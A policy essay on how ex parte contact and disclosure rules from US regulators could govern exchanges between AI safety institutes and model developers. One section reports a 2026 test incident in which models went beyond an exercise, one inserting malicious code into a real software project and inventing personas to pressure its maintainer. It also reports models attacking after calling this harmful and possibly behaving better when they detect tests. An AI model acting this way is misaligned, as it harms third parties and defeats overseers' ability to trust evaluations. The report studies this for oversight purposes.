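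There is little evidence that publishing short summaries of meetings deters people from meeting regulators. Railways and their customers kept asking for meetings after the Surface Transportation Board required summaries, and Elisse Walter saw no change in her meetings at the Securities and Exchange Commission after it began publishing logs. A summary can report the data and arguments without attributing every remark to a person, which removes much of the reason to perform for an audience. But this evidence comes almost entirely from people trying to influence a rule, so it is weaker for confidential technical exchange.

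The Surface Transportation Board may soon provide a closer test. In its 2026 notice, the Board raised the possibility of letting staff settle technical questions about evidence directly with a company, even in some adjudications, if a summary went into the docket. It asked for help defining "technical and clarifying" so that companies could not use these conversations to argue their case. In *STB Must Reject Rail Industry's Request to Broaden Ex Parte Communications* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, opposed widening private contacts. The Board's *2Q Report on Pending Regulatory Proceedings 2026* (2026) still listed the matter as undecided.

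## What AI safety institutes and developers now exchange and disclose

AI safety institutes get much of their evidence through confidential technical exchanges with developers, the kind of contact we know least about from studies of older regulators. Developers give the institutes unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, and discuss the test results in private. The American and British institutes cannot penalize developers, but the European Union's AI Office can impose large fines.

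### Who can penalize a developer

The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, mentions no penalty for a developer that withholds a model or withdraws from its agreement.

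Other parts of the Commerce Department have more power than CAISI. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos models after the department raised concerns that users could get around the safeguards. The government later restored access (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Jones does not say whether CAISI's tests played any part in the ban. But a developer that tells CAISI about a weakness is telling a department that can raise concerns about its products, so the exchange is closer to regulation than the word "voluntary" suggests.

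Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power to demand a model or fine a company. Hersey (2025) wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that in September 2025 no rule required developers to share their models with American or British testers, although the largest developers were doing so.

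The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those that run chatbots. Under articles 91 to 93 of the act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model or have outside experts test it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the act gave the Commission the power to fine them from August 2026.

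This makes the AI Office much more like the FCC or the NRC than the other two are. When its staff ask a developer how a model works, the answer may become evidence in a case against that developer.

### What passes each way

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST says developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can find capabilities the safeguards might hide. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and a task force of national security experts from several agencies regularly gives feedback. Many people outside the office that signed the agreement may therefore learn a developer's secrets.

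AISI gets similar access. For a report on model behaviour in October 2026, its researchers could read the full written reasoning of every model they analysed, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, with the filters against hacking turned off. According to its list of publications, AISI has also tested whether developers' internal systems for monitoring their own models fail under attack, which would teach it more about a company's defences than most outsiders learn.

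In return, the developers get test results and advice. NIST says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the testers' comments are meant to change the product. People also move between the two sides. AISI said in a February 2024 progress report that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind. An institute can hardly avoid this when so many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that build them, but it means some testers will deal with former colleagues.

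The AI Office receives documents more routinely. Many developers have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they meet the act's requirements. Its safety chapter commits them to give the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most capable models, normally by the time they release it. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publishing one would help to assess or reduce the risks.

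AISI publishes much more about named models. With its American counterpart, it released joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. A year after that, it published findings on three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Some of its results embarrass developers. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. An institute that merely spoke for the industry would be unlikely to publish this. However, AISI's publications cannot show whether it withheld or softened other findings.

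CAISI's announcement gives the number of its evaluations but does not list the models, dates or results.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

A security incident at AISI led to an unusually full disclosure of what a tester and a developer had learned from each other. In July 2026, AISI was running a hacking exercise in which several models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It had deliberately left the models connected to the internet. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic.

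AISI published its findings a week later in its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

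In the report, AISI was also frank about its own part. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of bounds. AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of why the model had behaved this way. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the record of the run up to the moment before the attack and had it condensed into a summary, as happens routinely when a model works on a long task. They added facts to the summary that suggested the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation without internet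 access.

With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when the researchers let it continue the task instead of asking, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

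These findings are detailed enough for other researchers to dispute, yet publishing them did not expose the confidential information behind them. The report quotes the model's reasoning at length but replaces the maintainer's name, the exercise's code name and other identifying details with placeholders, so readers can follow how Mythos 5 justified the attack without learning whom it targeted.

AISI and Anthropic had agreed that a few researchers at each organization could analyse the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. AISI based its results on the complete transcripts and said it was sharing them with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. FERC's non-public file for security matters similarly allows someone other than the agency and the company to check the evidence, because the parties to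 a case can read it if they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

An outside check was particularly useful here because neither author was neutral. AISI had left the internet connection open, and Anthropic had trained the model. After the August disclosure, Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's point is fair, but it also directs attention to the tester.

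Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) matched AISI's count of unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they explained the better behaviour of newer models differently. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models more often detect that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues thought such detection might partly explain the good results of Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

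The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the newer models, because a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test may not behave well in use. If AISI and Anthropic had negotiated a joint statement, the public might never have learned that they disagreed.

The two studies reveal much less about how the organizations dealt with each other. AISI's summary says they worked closely and shared and discussed their findings with each other. It does not say whether Anthropic asked for changes to AISI's draft or whether AISI made any. Under the FCC's permit-but-disclose rule, a company that argued for a milder conclusion in a meeting about a proposed rule would have to file a summary of its argument.

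Anthropic has gone further with incidents in its own tests. In September 2026 it described four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during exercises built by an outside partner. It released one complete transcript and allowed its employees to give METR confidential information. It also withdrew part of its first account, from July, which had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows the danger of a tester relying on a developer's first explanation.

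### Why developers restrict access

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organizations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

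The release came about a month after AISI's report on Mythos 5. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic was retaliating, and the recent export ban on the earlier generation is a simpler explanation. AISI did eventually get access, since its October study includes Mythos 5.1. Still, an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill has to consider how the developer will react to unfavorable findings. The NRC has much less reason to worry about this because it can order a reactor to shut down.

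Developers give security as another reason. After the incidents in its tests, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they can run an unreleased model without its safeguards against hacking. These requirements seem reasonable, since a partner's faulty set-up had connected Anthropic's models to the internet. But a developer that decides which testers are secure enough also decides who can evaluate its products.

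Competition is the most familiar reason for withholding information. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety for not disclosing the model's size or how it was trained. These are good reasons to keep details from rivals or criminals, but weaker reasons to keep them from a government tester that can protect secrets. The companies in de Figueiredo and Tiller's study of FCC lobbying likewise seemed to worry more about leaks to competitors than about publicity.

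### What existing law makes public

No special disclosure rule covers the institutes' conversations with developers, but general laws on lobbying and official information reach some of them.

| | Published routinely | Available on request | Main protection for company secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Meetings between lobbyists and commissioners, their advisers or Commission managers | Documents, under Regulation 1049/2001 | Commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure |
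| United Kingdom | Meetings between outside organizations and ministers or the most senior officials | Information, under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* | Trade secrets and commercial interests, subject to a public-interest test; information received in confidence |
| United States | Companies' quarterly lobbying reports, which name agencies and issues but not individual meetings | Records, under the *Freedom of Information Act* | Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information |

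The EU's rules are the most demanding. In 2025 the Commission extended the duty to publish meetings from its top officials to all its managers, and it now also requires minutes. Lobbyists must ordinarily join a public register before they can meet these officials. An AI Office engineer who isn't a manager can still talk to a developer without publishing anything. The Commission's original 2014 rules also left out meetings held as part of a formal administrative procedure. If the same exclusion applied to an investigation under the *AI Act*, it would exempt from publication the meetings where a developer has the most at stake.

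Britain's returns would list a meeting between the technology secretary and the head of Anthropic, usually with a few words about its purpose, but not a call between an AISI researcher and the team that trained Mythos 5. Britain's register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a developer's own staff do not have to join it.

American law does not generally require agencies to log their meetings. Anyone can ask CAISI for its records, but exemption 4 of the *Freedom of Information Act* lets it withhold much of what a developer has told it. The Supreme Court widened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Many lower courts had previously required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The exemption now applies at least when a company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under a promise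 of secrecy. The *Trade Secrets Act* also makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information without authorization.

These exemptions protect what a company says more than the fact that it met an official. An American agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The released material would often include the date of a meeting and the names of those present. The larger obstacle is that somebody has to request the record, as the campaigners did in the coal case.

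### Access to the drafting of the EU code

The EU's code of practice caused a dispute about access before it took effect. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* that developers had better access than other participants. Developers attended special workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Others mostly had to comment in writing or attend very large online meetings, where they could vote on which questions the organizers should answer.

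Some of this inequality comes from the *AI Act*. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while campaign groups and academics may "support the process". The workshops also have a practical justification, since developers know which tests are feasible and a voluntary code is little use if they refuse to sign it. But the AI Office now uses the code to judge whether those developers are obeying the law. Drafting it was effectively rulemaking, and the imbalance at the workshops is much like the one researchers found in meetings on the Dodd-Frank financial rules.

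### Evidence of industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on American AI policy in January and February 2024. They promised anonymity to the interviewees, who came from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

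Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and selective release of information in nine. A former congressional staff member said companies prefer to argue over technical details because they know those details better than anyone else.

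Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They feared weak or absent regulation more than rules designed to keep out new competitors, which came up in only three interviews. Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that companies that publicly support regulation are often much less supportive in private.

One European interviewee cited Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry. The same interviewee thought the period before anyone drafts a law might be the most important, which agrees with what Libgober and Yackee found about early contacts at American agencies. Another interviewee thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings might help slightly, and most of the experts doubted that transparency alone would be enough.

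The study is a good guide to what informed people were worried about, but it doesn't measure influence. The sample was small and not random, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. The study also excluded the companies' staff, who knew most about what the companies had tried. No country represented in the study was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could say little about how companies behave towards a regulator with enforcement powers.

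Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used published material instead. They compiled a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and news reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published between 2023 and 2025 around the final negotiations on the *AI Act* and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances.

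The most common instances were arguments that regulation is unnecessary or outdated, such as the claim that it stifles innovation, and violations or disputed readings of copyright, privacy, competition and other laws. The list also covers lobbying, political donations and former officials who go to work for AI companies.

These numbers measure how often journalists and other writers described such conduct, not how often it happened or whether it worked. Articles published around a summit are likely to contain more lobbying and slogans than articles from an ordinary week. The study's definition of capture is also broad. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture requires moving a regulator away from the public interest, and a company that breaks copyright law may do harm without doing that. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics. It recommends binding rules on dealings between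 government and industry but did not test whether such rules work.

Neither study looked closely at exchanges between developers and the people who test their models. The interviews were mostly about legislation, and newspapers can rarely report on confidential technical meetings. Hersey wrote in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships" with the testing bodies as part of an attempt to avoid strict rules. This may be right, but testers also need a close relationship with a developer to get an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

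### What the bills in Congress would change

Three proposals before the US Congress, none of them law as of 4 December 2026, would turn some of these technical conversations into arguments about a government decision. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described the proposals that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

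Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bring the biggest change, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Suppose a developer's engineer tells CAISI today that a model sometimes helps with a dangerous request if the user rephrases it. CAISI learns something useful but has no approval to grant or refuse. If the developer were applying for approval, the same remark could affect whether it could release the model, and so could a tester's private reply that the flaw looked minor.

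Approval of this kind would be a "license" under the Administrative Procedure Act, but section 557(d) would restrict private contacts about it only if Congress also required a hearing on the record. Without that requirement, developers could keep arguing their case in private unless the new law or the regulator added an ex parte rule.

The act's separation-of-functions rule would not help much either, because it exempts applications for initial licences. If every new model needed its own approval, this exemption could cover most of the regulator's work.

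Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but it would let the government block a dangerous model. Unlike a decision on an application for approval, a decision to block a model may grow out of routine testing, so the case may have no obvious beginning. Officials might discuss the model's faults with the developer for months before announcing that they were considering blocking it.

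The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Company staff might then be more guarded with the evaluators, because an honest account of a model's faults could help someone suing the company.

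## How ex parte rules would work at an AI safety institute

Applying ex parte rules to an AI safety institute relies on analogy. The rules developed at agencies that grant licences, set prices and write regulations, while the institutes mostly test models and report what they find. Some writers have proposed related measures, but nobody appears to have published detailed contact rules for an institute.

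Birhane and colleagues want binding rules on dealings between government and the AI industry generally. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), asks Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) warns that close relations with industry could lead to capture, and argues that institutes can work with companies more easily if they leave regulation to other agencies. None of the three specifies who may call whom or what they must write down afterwards.

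### Four questions about a contact

An institute could sort its contacts with developers by asking whether a decision is pending, whether the contact could change it, who is present, and whether the content is secret.

At older agencies, a pending decision usually has a formal starting point, such as a published proposal or a notice of hearing. An institute that approves nothing has no such starting point, so a developer could correctly object that, under section 557(d), there are no "merits" to argue in private. But the institute decides what to publish about a named model, and officials elsewhere may act on what it publishes.

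Events in the United States in 2026 weaken the objection further. President Trump's executive order on AI, signed in June, disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Later that month, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration cleared the model for a broad launch in July. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but did not publish it.

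The think tank, a critic of the administration, calls this a de facto licensing system. That label is debatable, since no statute requires a developer to ask permission. But OpenAI changed a launch after private talks with officials, and an institute's test results could easily influence a similar decision.

An institute should count as a pending decision any finding it plans to publish about a named model, and any advice to an official who could restrict that model. The decision becomes pending when staff start drafting the finding or learn that the official is considering action. If the rules applied only from a later point, they would miss the early period, when private contacts seem to matter most at other agencies.

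A contact could change the decision if it bears on what the institute will find or advise, as a complaint that the test prompts were unfair does and a question about how to load the model does not. Much of what engineers discuss falls in between. If a developer points out that the testers ran the model without its newest safety filter, it is helping them to test properly and also arguing against their result. Nobody can separate the two during a conversation, so it seems best to let the testers talk to developers and require them to write down what they heard.

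Who is present matters because a tester can check a developer's claim, while a senior official may have to take it on trust. A claim is also easier to test if someone who disagrees can hear it. FERC relies on opponents for this, but an institute examining an unreleased model may have none to invite, because rivals and campaign groups don't know the model exists.

The institute can keep a record even if the content is secret, but it has to limit who reads the record and may have to delay publishing it. A launch date stops being sensitive on launch day, while a method for getting a model to help design a pathogen may never be safe to publish.

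The table applies these questions to six kinds of work. The entries are suggestions drawn from the older agencies' rules, and none is existing law for an institute.

| Kind of contact | Pending decision it could change | Who may take part | What the institute records and publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine testing | Usually none | Testers and the developer's engineers, in private | A log entry, with names held back until the model's release |
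| Comments on a draft finding | The finding | The developer, in writing or in a call that the testers summarize | The main objections and any resulting changes, published with the finding |
| Standard-setting | A general standard | Anyone, in private | A summary of each meeting within days |
| Release approval | Approval of one model | Testers may talk to the developer; deciders hear arguments only on the record | The arguments and evidence, with secrets in a restricted file |
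| Enforcement | A penalty or an order | Investigators may talk to the developer; deciders hear from both only on the record | The record, at the latest when the case ends |
| Emergency | Possibly a restriction | Anyone may call anyone at once | A prompt internal record, and a public summary once the danger has passed |

Standard-setting is the easiest case because it closely resembles the rulemakings for which the FCC designed its permit-but-disclose rule. If such a rule had covered the drafting of the EU's code of practice, other participants could have read what developers argued in their special workshops.

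The EU offers a possible template for handling comments on draft findings. The European Commission's draft procedural rules for AI Act cases would let developers submit written observations on preliminary findings, with at least 14 days to reply, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Written comments leave a record, so no one has to reconstruct a conversation from memory. The draft rules would also let the Commission keep a model off the market before finishing a case if it saw an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. A developer facing such an order will want to call officials immediately, and the officials will need its technical knowledge.

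A badly designed rule could do the most harm to routine testing. Developers give the American and British institutes access voluntarily, and they could withdraw it if the rule exposed their plans or annoyed them. An institute can reduce this risk by writing the log itself, so that the developer files nothing, and by agreeing with the developer before testing starts on what the log will contain. The railways kept seeking meetings with the Surface Transportation Board, which is mildly encouraging, but they had no unreleased model to protect. An institute that can't compel access should begin with a simple log of testing contacts and save the heavier duties for contacts about its findings.

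### A disputed finding and a telephone call

A hypothetical case shows how differently the older agencies' rules would work. Suppose a developer called Alder has finished a new model, and a future law requires the institute's director to approve it before release. The director will refuse approval if the model's safeguards fail in more than 5% of attempts to get help writing malicious software. The example includes an approval requirement because the FERC and NRC bans would begin only if there were a formal case of this kind.

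On Monday 1 March, Alder applies for approval and gives the institute's testers access to the model. Engineers at Alder and the institute talk most days. On Wednesday 10 March, a university laboratory joins the case as a party and disputes Alder's claim that the safeguards are reliable. On Monday 15 March, the testers send Alder a draft finding that the safeguards failed in 18 of 120 attempts, or 15%.

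Alder's engineers telephone the testers on Wednesday 17 March. They argue that the testers left out the company's newest filter and that it would have prevented 15 of the 18 failures, cutting the failure rate to 2.5%. On Thursday the institute announces a hearing on the laboratory's objection. On Friday 19 March Alder's chief executive telephones the director. He repeats the point about the filter and adds that the company would lose its largest customer if there were a delay.

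In the table, "FCC-style" means the permit-but-disclose rule.

| Event | FCC-style | FERC-style | NRC-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: Alder applies and testing begins | No filing, because Alder has no opponent | No limit, because nobody disputes the application | A planned technical meeting that day needs a notice by 19 February, though staff can close it to protect trade secrets; site visits need no notice |
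| 10 March: the laboratory objects | Alder must now summarize its private arguments | The ban begins for the director and for testers involved in the decision | No change |
| 15 March: the testers send the draft | Alder need not disclose what the testers sent | Testers involved in the decision must send the draft to the laboratory too | The testers may send it to Alder |
| 17 March: the engineers' call | Legal; Alder files a summary by 19 March, with secrets redacted | Prohibited, unless the laboratory has notice and can join | Clarifying questions need no summary; for a fuller argument, staff should arrange a meeting, normally with ten days' notice |
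| 18 March: the hearing notice | No change, if the case stays permit-but-disclose | No change | The ban begins for the director and her advisers |
| 19 March: the chief executive's call | Legal; Alder files a summary by 23 March | Prohibited; the director promptly submits a summary for the public file, and a public list mentions it within 14 days | Prohibited; the director promptly puts a memorandum on the public record and sends it to the parties |

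Suppose the laboratory's researchers have found that the new filter misses requests written in less common languages. The director plans to decide on 31 March and needs to hear this before then.

Under the FCC-style rule, the laboratory can read Alder's account of the chief executive's call on 23 March, which leaves eight days to answer it. But Alder writes that account and may redact the description of the filter as a trade secret, in which case the laboratory would have to guess what to rebut.

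Under the FERC-style rule, the director ordinarily may not rely on the call, and the laboratory can read her summary and reply. If she submits the summary on Monday 22 March, the public list naming the chief executive could appear as late as 5 April, after the decision. The laboratory would have to check the file itself to learn of the call before the decision.

The FERC-style rule also disrupts the testing most. From 10 March, testers who help to prepare the decision can't discuss the merits privately with Alder's engineers, so a single objection stops the conversation midway. They could continue on the record, with the laboratory's staff on the call, but Alder would hardly want to describe an unreleased filter to outsiders.

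The NRC-style rule lets the engineers keep talking, because its ban covers only the director and her advisers. Its weakness is that it starts late. If the chief executive had called on Wednesday, a day before the hearing notice, the call would have been legal and nobody would have had to record it, unless he already knew the notice was coming.

An institute with power over releases should probably combine these rules. The testers could talk to Alder throughout, as at the NRC, but they would write a short account of the 17 March call because Alder was disputing a finding. The ban on private argument with the director would start with the application, whether or not anyone had objected. When the chief executive telephoned, the director would ask him to put his point in writing so that the testers and the laboratory could examine it.

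Officials can often be stricter than their rules require. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules governing off-the-record communications (Rule 2201)* lets FERC staff decline private conversations that the rule permits, and generally lets them publish exempt ones that they could keep off the public record. An AI safety institute's director could do the same without waiting for a new law.

Much less of this would apply to the American and British institutes as they are now. There would be no application, objector or hearing, so only the finding would be pending. The testers could still summarize the engineers' call and the director the chief executive's, and the institute could publish both summaries with the finding. Readers would then see that Alder had asked for a lower figure and whether the institute had changed the figure.

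### When the call goes to a minister instead

Instead of calling the director, Alder's chief executive might call the minister responsible for the institute, who can then call the director for him. This is a serious objection, because ministers and White House officials make some of the most important decisions about AI, and an institute's own rule doesn't bind them. In its statement about GPT-5.6, OpenAI refers only to "the U.S. government", so readers can't tell whether the request came from testers, the Commerce Department or the White House.

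The institute can at least record the messages it receives. If the minister passes on Alder's complaint about a draft finding, the director can put the message in the file, as she would if it came directly from Alder. The institute's rule could also copy section 557(d)'s ban on getting someone else to make a prohibited contact.

Recording the message won't help if the minister orders the institute to soften its finding. A stronger safeguard would be a commitment, made before any dispute, to publish the testers' conclusions and let the minister disagree in public. Even that would depend on ministers keeping the commitment, because both institutes are part of government departments.

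Private auditors raise a similar problem. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model law in 2025 under which independent auditors would certify a developer's safeguards. A new federal office would review the audits before issuing deployment permits. Under such a law, a developer could direct most of its persuasion at the auditor, before the federal office began its review. An AI regulator could extend its contact rule to these auditors, as FERC does to its environmental contractors, and require them to record developers' comments on draft audit conclusions.

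Investors, trade associations and former colleagues could also carry a company's messages to the institute. A rule can forbid a company to use them in this way, but violations would be hard to detect. PG&E's emails stayed private for years, and an old friend who mentioned Alder's problem over lunch would leave even less evidence. The institute could ask anyone who raises a pending finding whom they represent, which the FCC's rules still do not require people to disclose.

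### A log with delayed detail

The institute can promptly record in a public contact log that a contact took place and what it was about, and add the details later. For Alder's first week, the public entry might read "pre-release testing, four technical calls". After the release, the institute would add Alder's name, the dates, the participants and a fuller description of the subject.

Developers may object that even a bare entry reveals their launch dates. Suppose an institute usually receives a model about four weeks before its release. Competitors who saw an entry dated 1 March and naming Alder would expect a launch around the end of the month, and investors could trade on that information. The institute could hide most of it by publishing entries about unreleased models in quarterly batches, without names or exact dates. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so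 readers might still guess which one was involved, but they would have little idea when it planned to launch.

The delay needs a limit, such as one year. Otherwise a developer that cancelled a model after bad test results could keep its contacts hidden from the public permanently, and those may be the ones outsiders most need to know about. The institute could extend the delay if the model was still in development when the year ended, but it should have to give a reason.

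Delay also gives officials time to edit the record before it is published. An inspector general or a legislature's auditor could receive each complete entry on the day the institute makes it, and later compare it with the published version. The auditor would then avoid the record gaps that limited the audit of the NRC's drop-in meetings.

The log should cover calls the institute makes as well as those it receives. If testers telephone Alder 40 times to ask how its filter works, a total number of calls could make Alder look like an aggressive lobbyist. Recording who asked for each contact would prevent this and add only one word per entry.

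### A restricted file for cleared reviewers

The institute could keep a non-public file, like FERC's file for security matters, so that a small group of reviewers can check whether a developer's technical claims are true, which they couldn't do from a log alone. Reviewers would need signed non-disclosure agreements and, where necessary, security clearance. In the Alder case, the file would contain the test results, the company's description of the filter and the testers' notes of the 17 March call.

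FERC's file is open to the parties in a case, but an institute that only publishes findings has no parties. It would have to choose who reviews its file, preferably before any dispute arises, so that it can't pick people who will agree with it. Candidates include university researchers, independent testing organizations and another country's institute. The American and British institutes have already evaluated models together, which suggests they can share at least some confidential material.

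Few outsiders know enough to dispute a frontier developer's account of its own model, and those who do often depend on developers for access, funding or future jobs. Von Knebel's warning about regulators without independent expertise applies to outside critics too. Opening a file to the public won't create independent experts, so an institute would also need to pay reviewers from public funds, give them enough time and computing power to rerun disputed tests, and publish their conflicts of interest. Digital Watch reports that the Commission's draft rules would require the experts it appoints to remain independent throughout their appointment.

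Even two or three good reviewers could help. One of them might think to try Alder's filter in other languages, which someone with only the log entry could not do. Each reviewer could then publish a short statement on whether the secret evidence supports the institute's conclusion and whether any change made in response to the developer's objections was justified. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would not work for the institute or the developer.

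Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Some of the material, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, could be dangerous as well as commercially sensitive. The institute could keep such material on its own premises and record who opens it. It could also let a developer object to a particular reviewer on competition or security grounds, and have someone other than the developer decide whether the objection is sound.

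### Separating testers from deciders

Separation of functions suits AI better than a ban on all private contact, because testers need to talk to developers constantly and the people who decide on a release do not. One team would test the model and discuss it freely with the developer. A second group would decide whether to approve or restrict it, using the test report, the developer's written reply and any responses from outsiders.

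*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* supports a strong form of this, in which the institute advises regulators and another agency makes the decisions. But it also reports a worry that voluntary cooperation could make governments less willing to regulate effectively. The institute's friendly relations with developers could become an argument against giving any agency the power to decide, which would leave no one with the authority to act on the institute's tests.

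Even with separation, the director can still hear Alder's arguments through the testers. After weeks of daily calls, a tester may sincerely repeat Alder's case without thinking of it as Alder's. A ban like the NRC's on using permitted conversations as a conduit would be hard to enforce when testers don't notice they are doing it. Testers could instead list the developer's main arguments in their report and state which ones they accepted, so that the director would know where an idea had come from.

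A director who can't talk informally with her own testers may also misunderstand a technical report, and an institute with few experts may struggle to staff separate groups of testers and deciders. The director could still question the testers in writing or in a meeting open to the parties. If evaluators worked inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, there would be more reason to keep them out of the decision, because they would spend their days with the company's staff. The institute could also rotate them between companies, as the NRC does with resident inspectors.

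In the United States, CAISI is part of the department that restricted exports of Anthropic's models. Putting testers and export-control officials in different offices would achieve little if both reported privately to the commerce secretary about the same model. The rule separating them would also have to cover the secretary's staff, at least while a decision about that model was pending.

### Security information that Congress has already exempted

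Three US statutes already let companies give the government some security information without regard to any ex parte rule. The statutes concern threats to computer systems or critical infrastructure, not AI in particular.

The *Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002* covers information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about the security of critical systems such as power grids. The U.S. Code (2024) exempts this information from "any agency rules or judicial doctrine regarding ex parte communications". To qualify, a company must mark the information with a statement that it expects this protection or, if it shared the information in conversation, send such a statement within a reasonable time afterward.

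This act is in force and has no expiry date. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that, in November 2026, companies that volunteered reports of cyberattacks could still get the act's protection from disclosure. But a company can't use the act to argue for a licence in secret, because the act's definition of a voluntary submission excludes anything that a company submits, or an agency relies on, as a basis for a licence or permit, and anything submitted during regulatory proceedings. It also wouldn't protect what a developer tells CAISI directly, because CAISI belongs to a different department.

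The *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", roughly the technical signs of an attack or of a weakness that attackers could use. Under section 1504(d)(4) of title 6, sharing these with the government is not subject to agency rules or "any judicial doctrine regarding ex parte communications with a decision-making official". The technical details of hackers using a developer's model to break into a hospital would probably qualify, but the developer's complaint about the wording of a test report would not.

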